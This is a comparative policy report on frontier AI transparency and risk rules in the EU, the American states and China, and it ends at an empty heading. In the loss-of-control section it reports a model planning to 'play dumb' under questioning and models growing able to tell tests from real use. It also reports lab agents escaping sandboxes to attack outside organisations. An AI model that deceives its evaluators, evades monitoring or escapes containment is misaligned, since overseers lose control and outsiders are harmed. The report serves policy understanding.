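# AI transparency and systemic-risk rules in the European Union, the United States and China

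## What the rules cover: models, severe risks and three kinds of disclosure

The European Union, the United States and China all regulate, or try to steer, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of their rules require transparency, so a developer has to disclose what went into a model, how it performed in tests, or which texts and images a machine produced. Others require the developer to look for and reduce the worst harms to which a model could contribute, known as systemic risks in EU law and catastrophic risks in California's law. Several laws combine the two kinds of rule by requiring developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks.

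### From training run to product

Most of these rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, from translation to programming, and which firms can build into many products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how a developer makes one. The developer first collects and cleans an immense body of text, images and other data. It then pre-trains the model, which is a network of numerical values called parameters or weights. As the model processes billions or trillions of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A leading run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify,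 as in mathematics or code. By the end of 2025, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The finished model is a very large file of numbers. To make it usable, a company adds an interface, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools such as web search. The model and these additions together form an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. AI agents plan and carry out tasks with a browser or other software. The European Commission, the EU's executive, advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. The distinction matters because EU law can apply one set of duties to the model and another to the system around it.

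Developers release models in two main ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers use the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

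Developers have much more control over a hosted model after release than over one with open weights. A host can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or close an account. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts a hosted model while running, in order to generate code that antivirus software will miss. Bengio and colleagues point out that this malware is easy to disrupt because the host can suspend the attacker's account. These measures don't work on a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. Nobody can recall the copy, its safeguards are easier to remove, and its owner can use it where no one is monitoring. Open weights also bring large benefits to researchers and to firms with little money, and Chinese developers have released many such models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI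 Safety Governance Framework 2.0, guidance that two bodies under China's internet regulator published in September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One of those risks, which doesn't involve malice, is that a defect in a popular base model can spread to every product that others build on it.

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Outsiders know least about this use, and a rule that applies only after release could miss it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) close part of this gap by treating a model as "on the market" if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU.

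An AI model may pass through several firms before it reaches its user. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software company builds it into a tool for reading contracts, and a law firm buys the tool. The laboratory is the developer. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it becomes a "provider" when it places the model on the market under its own name. The software company is a downstream provider because it integrates the model into a system. The law firm is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A laboratory that sells its own chatbot is both a provider and a downstream provider. A company that pays someone else to train a model and then markets it is the provider. A company that modifies a model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified version.

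These labels determine what each organization has to know. The laboratory has the test results and the training data, the software company knows what the tool is for, and only the law firm sees which clients' papers go into it.

### Measuring a training run

Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models need a measure that developers can apply early, ideally before training ends. Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the abbreviation as a speed where the laws mean a total.

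For many language models a rule of thumb gives the figure:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

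In the European Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters takes more compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens. This is why regulators prefer compute to size alone as a measure. A developer could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in EU law, by training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

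A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, training an image model for 200,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

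Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. The last exclusion leaves a gap, because a model can gain a good deal of ability through distillation while adding little to its own total. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and training compute doesn't include the latter. The Commission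 calls training compute an imperfect proxy but keeps it as the most suitable measure for now.

### The severe risks

Four risks recur in the debate: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company that follows the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code must assess all four.

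The fear about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give an untrained person help that once required a specialist. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is difficult to assess how far the need for materials and equipment still stops novices. Chinese officials share the worry. The Framework 2.0, as quoted by China Daily, warns that AI could be "exploited by extremists or terrorists to acquire relevant know-how", and one of its remedies is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

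The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. According to CSIS, the White House considered government review before release because the model could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Defenders need the same skill to repair their software, so a filter that refuses every question about security flaws would hurt them too.

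Manipulation means changing what people believe or do at scale, through propaganda, fraud or a chatbot that exploits a lonely user's trust. There is plenty of laboratory evidence for it. In one experiment with 25,982 participants, AI-written messages moved opinions on policy by 9 percentage points and human-written ones by 8. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media came from AI, and reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message. This may partly explain why manipulation has a firmer place in European rules than in American ones.

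Loss of control is the most disputed of the four risks. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They judged that 2025 systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean test result less reassuring. In one experiment, researchers told a model to defend its goal at all costs and then let it read that the company would replace it. The model's written reasoning included a plan to "play dumb" when questioned. Because of the instruction, this is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows that a model can produce a deceptive strategy when a goal calls for one. In China, the Framework 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan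 and Singer add that a separate concern, control of political content, has driven most of the country's binding AI rules.

Lawmakers therefore have evidence of actual harm for some of these risks, but mostly experiments and theory for others. They may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. This makes disclosure attractive, because it produces evidence whether or not a particular fear turns out to be justified.

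### Three audiences for disclosure

A developer can disclose information to the public, to a regulator, or to the users and downstream firms that depend on the model. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets different requirements for the first two. A company that signs the code must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safety tests and their results, and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for them. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

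Publishing lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, and they may notice what an overstretched regulator misses. But a precise account of how a filter works also helps people get around it, and competitors can read published safety reports too. Confidential reporting avoids both problems but requires the public to trust that officials read the documents and act on them.

Downstream firms need more practical information. The company with the contract-reading tool wants to know what the model can do and where it fails, so that it can build a sound product and meet its own legal duties. The AI Act therefore requires model providers to prepare documentation for such firms. An ordinary user may need only a label identifying a text or picture as AI-generated. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the three jurisdictions converge most noticeably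 on these labels.

The word "transparent" therefore does not fully describe any regime. A developer that gives a ministry extensive documentation but publishes nothing is transparent to only one of the three audiences.

### Law, standard, code and promise

The legal force of a measure, such as testing a model for its use in cyberattacks, depends on where it is written. A law binds every company within its scope, and an authority can punish a breach. Official guidelines on a law are weaker. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Companies still have reason to follow the guidelines, because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

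A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to test, document or label something. Using one is often voluntary, but a law can attach consequences to it. In the EU, a company that follows an officially cited "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. In China, voluntary guidance can become binding quickly. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, issued its first AI safety framework in September 2024. Four months later, it issued a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by autumn 2025. Sheehan and Singer therefore see the non-binding framework as a preview of future rules.

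The EU's code of practice is a set of measures that companies may choose to sign up to. The duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs, so one that doesn't must show that it complies in some other way.

Company promises have the least force. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. No regulator can act against a company for breaking such a promise alone. But promises can become legal duties. CSIS observes that the most demanding American state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies can comply with these laws more easily because they already do much of what the laws require. It also means that industry practice has helped determine how much the laws require.

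### Four positions

The EU, the American states, the US federal government and China differ on which risks and models to cover, whether developers should report publicly or in confidence, and how soon they must report an incident. They also differ on who may hold back a model, how to label AI-generated content, and what a company gains by following a technical standard.

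## The European Union: binding duties on model providers, supervised by the AI Office

The main duties of model developers in the European Union are set by the AI Act, which is binding law in all 27 member states. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU. Article 53 sets duties for nearly all of these providers, and Article 55 adds heavier ones for the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on, while providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026.

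### Duties for every general-purpose model

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains four duties. Under the first, a provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, its training compute and its known or estimated energy consumption.

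A provider must also give firms that want to build on the model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. The article protects the provider's trade secrets, so these firms aren't entitled to them.

The third duty is to adopt a copyright policy. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. A newspaper, for example, can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The policy must explain how the provider will find and respect such reservations, if necessary with state-of-the-art technology.

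Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that necessarily produces a public document. Authors and publishers can use the summary to judge whether the provider is likely to have trained on their work.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Authorities that receive documents under the article must keep trade secrets confidential.

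### Additional duties for models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four more duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks across the Union, and they must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on, since anyone who steals the weights can use the model without its safeguards.

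The duty to assess risks covers those that may come from a model's development as well as its release or use. This wording has become important in the Commission's first dispute with developers.

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A provider could run a few superficial tests and call them state of the art, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise case by case. The Act therefore provides for codes of practice, which providers can rely on until harmonised standards exist.

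### What the Code of Practice adds

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code in consultation with industry and other groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not adhere to the code must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties, and the Commission assesses those means.

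The code has three chapters. In the transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping the documentation that Article 53 requires. The European Commission (2025) issued this chapter with a standard form that shows which items are for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream firms.

The copyright chapter sets out specific rules for the required policy. When signatories collect material from the web, they agree not to get around paywalls and to exclude sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. They also agree to follow robots.txt, the standard file websites use to bar automated crawlers, and other common machine-readable reservations of rights. Finally, they agree to take measures against outputs that reproduce protected works and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

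Both of these chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers covered by Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands that article's four duties into ten commitments in this chapter.

### From safety framework to model report

A provider starts with a general safety framework for its frontier models. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. The framework divides each risk into tiers. One tier might begin, for example, where a model could give a novice substantial help in producing a pathogen. The provider sets out the safeguards each tier will require and estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier. It also decides when during development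 its staff will run lighter tests, and who is responsible for managing the risks.

Each new model then goes through a full assessment. The provider must assess four risks named in the code, including biological weapons and loss of control, and look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, its staff test the model, work out how it could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

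The provider compares the results with its risk tiers, allows a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards or withhold the model. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or give access to a small group first. Security measures must protect the model's weights against the provider's own staff as well as outsiders.

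The provider puts all of this in a model report, which describes the model and the test results, explains why the provider considers the risk acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If a company justified a release because its model could not work unaided for more than an hour, for example, the AI Office would know to ask whether an upgrade had changed that. According to CSET, the provider has to repeat the process before any major deployment decision, including a significant update. For its most capable models, it normally has to send a revised report at least every six months.

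The law and the code together produce the following flow of documents.

| Document | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, national authorities | On request |
| Information on capabilities and limits | Downstream firms | Before they integrate the model |
| Summary of training content | The public | By the model's release |
| Safety framework | AI Office, in full | Within five business days of adoption |
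| Model report | AI Office, in full unless national security law forbids it | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Summaries of the framework and model report | The public | Only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

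The AI Office does not approve a model before release, and it may receive the report on the day the product goes on sale. The code sets the steps the provider must follow and requires it to show its reasoning to the regulator, but the provider decides how much risk is acceptable and makes the first judgement about whether its model meets that standard.

### Who signed, and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms without a frontier model, so the safety chapter barely affects them.

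xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety but found the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code at all (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes none of China's well-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

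Articles 53 and 55 still apply to Meta, and to any Chinese provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories of the code can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information, in greater detail. Signing could also help a provider that is fined, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

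### The powers that began in August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to providers, and it still prefers to begin that way. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says they will continue and perhaps intensify. Formal powers are for cases where dialogue falls short.

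Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, issues a formal alert about systemic risk. Christoph explains that the Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access through an API or to the source code. Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, from complying with a neglected duty to restricting or withdrawing the model. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as EU competition authorities often do.

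Fines back up all three powers. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the limit for providers with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

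The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses a corrective measure, or denies access to a model. The same ceiling applies to all four violations. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.) Before deciding, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

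The AI Office also needs to hear about problems that providers would rather not report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces three confidential channels. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool, and downstream firms can report the company whose model they use. Anyone else can file a complaint, but only about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, so a member of the public who suspects that a provider's safety tests were inadequate has no equally direct route.

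### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks to request information from companies. Reports differ on when it did so and how many companies were involved, mostly because they describe different moments. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August 2026. Its author, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, knows the document's heading, "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared two days later and said the Commission had acted that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives the later date of 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

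Sources differ on what the figure of more than 30 recipients covers. Euractiv uses it for the companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, applies it to the whole round of requests. Mätzler's description fits both accounts, since providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Most likely, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 providers about the general duties and asked a few of them about safety and security as well.

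Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's security questions covered how companies stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent its copyright questions to companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal enquiries. Euractiv had earlier found that, a year after the duty took effect, many laboratories had published only sketchy summaries or none.

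The Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. As late as 11 September, it would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a formal request.

### The dispute over escaped agents

The two companies soon became the centre of attention because AI agents at both had broken out of test environments during the summer and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

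On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

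The next step may be a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on anonymous sources, that the Commission is preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said on the record only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No proceedings were open in the first days of December.

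Any case would depend on whether the AI Act covers an accident during testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as an open question. The companies have a good argument that it does not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can respond that Article 55 obliges providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and that this duty would have little effect if it began only at release.

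A company would struggle to invoke the research exclusion for a model it had already released in the EU or used internally to run a service for others. The Commission has the weakest case against a prototype used only for research. Even then, it could ask whether the prototype's escape reveals poor security or poor risk assessment for the models the company has on the market.

A formal investigation would not mean that a fine is close. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, and then against several other platforms, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

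### The case for the European approach

The EU's first argument for common rules is about trade. Samwald and colleagues begin their chapter with the aim of improving the internal market, and put safety within that aim. Without a common law, each member state could write its own rules for AI models, and a company would have to comply with up to 27 sets of rules. Central enforcement matters for the same reason. National authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of being inconsistent and under-resourced. For general-purpose models, companies deal with one supervisor, as do downstream firms that want to complain about a supplier.

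The Commission also promises legal certainty to companies that sign the code, since they know in advance which documents and procedures the AI Office will look for. The Commission says that following the code takes less effort than proving compliance by other methods.

Another argument is that duties should fall on the party with the knowledge to fulfil them. A company that buys access to a model cannot inspect its training data or repeat its safety tests at reasonable cost. If the law placed all responsibility on the companies that make final products, thousands of them would have to investigate the same model from the outside, and most would fail. The AI Act requires the model provider to do the work once and pass on the results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules do not unduly burden most developers, who can innovate with existing models.

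These duties also bind everyone, which protects careful companies from competitors that save money by testing less. CSET considers the safety chapter a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices" that could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely. Most of the leading American developers have adopted it, but Meta and the Chinese developers have not, so the AI Office has to rely on the Act's more general wording for some important models.

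### Cost, vagueness and the AI Office's capacity

Critics objected to the code's burden while experts were still writing it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and that measures should define the outcome and leave the method to the company. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final text states that the code creates no new obligations and imposes no additional burdens.

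This is legally correct, since no company has to sign, but it is an incomplete answer in practice. If the code goes far beyond what companies did before, as CSET believes, then following it adds work, and so does finding another way to satisfy the Commission. The burden is easier to defend for the companies that carry most of it, because a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford outside evaluators and a safety report. For a small firm with an ordinary general-purpose model, the relevant costs come from Article 53, mainly from the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary.

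Others find the law too vague, since terms such as "sufficiently detailed", "adequate" and "state of the art" are open to dispute. The Commission's guidelines help, but they don't bind the Court of Justice, so a company could follow them and still lose there. The usual reply is that a precise rule would become outdated, because a test that was demanding in 2024 may reveal little about a model from 2026. This is convincing for evaluations, where methods change quickly, but less so for the training summary, where a template can settle most of the questions. It is also difficult to meet both this objection and the previous one, because a more precise code is usually more prescriptive.

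Other critics want the EU to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and two other organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims independently, including how much compute a company used and how its model performed in evaluations. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal power to test a model, but it is unclear whether the Commission has the staff to do so.

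Before the powers took effect, Christoph called the AI Office significantly under-resourced. The unit for models with systemic risk was small, and the supply of independent experts who could evaluate such models was even smaller. Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 reform of the Act, has added to the AI Office's workload by putting it in charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms.

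The Commission replies that it has built the structures and skills it needs. It has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. It can also draw on other EU bodies. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

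The AI Office questioned more than 30 companies within a month of receiving its powers. Judging the answers takes more expertise, because its staff have to recognise when a developer has chosen an easy test and sometimes run a harder one themselves. The Office has to compete for people with these skills against the developers it supervises.

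## American states: published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and audits

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most serious risks of frontier AI models. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the main binding duties on these risks come from the states. Like the EU code, the state laws rely on a safety framework that the developer writes for itself, but they require the largest developers to publish it. The state can sue a company that does not follow its own framework.

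California acted first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024. Newsom argued that a law for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, who published recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53, a narrower and less strict bill, to carry out those recommendations.

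### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than a set amount of compute and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

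The framework must cover ten topics. The company must explain, for example, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also address the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

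Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need only report basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card, the document that leading laboratories already publish with a new model. A company may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

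A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If a laboratory spends six months using an unreleased model to write its software, the state should receive two summaries on the default schedule, but the public may learn nothing until the model's release. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential channel for these summaries and for reports of serious incidents. The summaries and reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

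### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

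The whistleblower protection is strong, but it covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. It is also liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

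### What New York and Illinois add

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

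The main addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a specialised supervisor, an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their major owners, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without registering, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to register. Registration does not involve testing the model.

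The office can also write rules, and may consider requiring companies to publish or report more than the Act does. This could become the most important difference from California, where a new duty for developers would usually require a new law. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act has no section on whistleblowers.

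Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which combines New York's registration system and penalties with whistleblower protection similar to California's. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to outside verification.

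The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

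The law entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency only to the redacted version of the audit report. If a company redacts too much, officials may have trouble seeing what the auditor found. An auditor can also certify that a company follows its framework without judging whether the framework is strict enough.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
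| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General also receives incident reports |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
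| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### The dispute over training data

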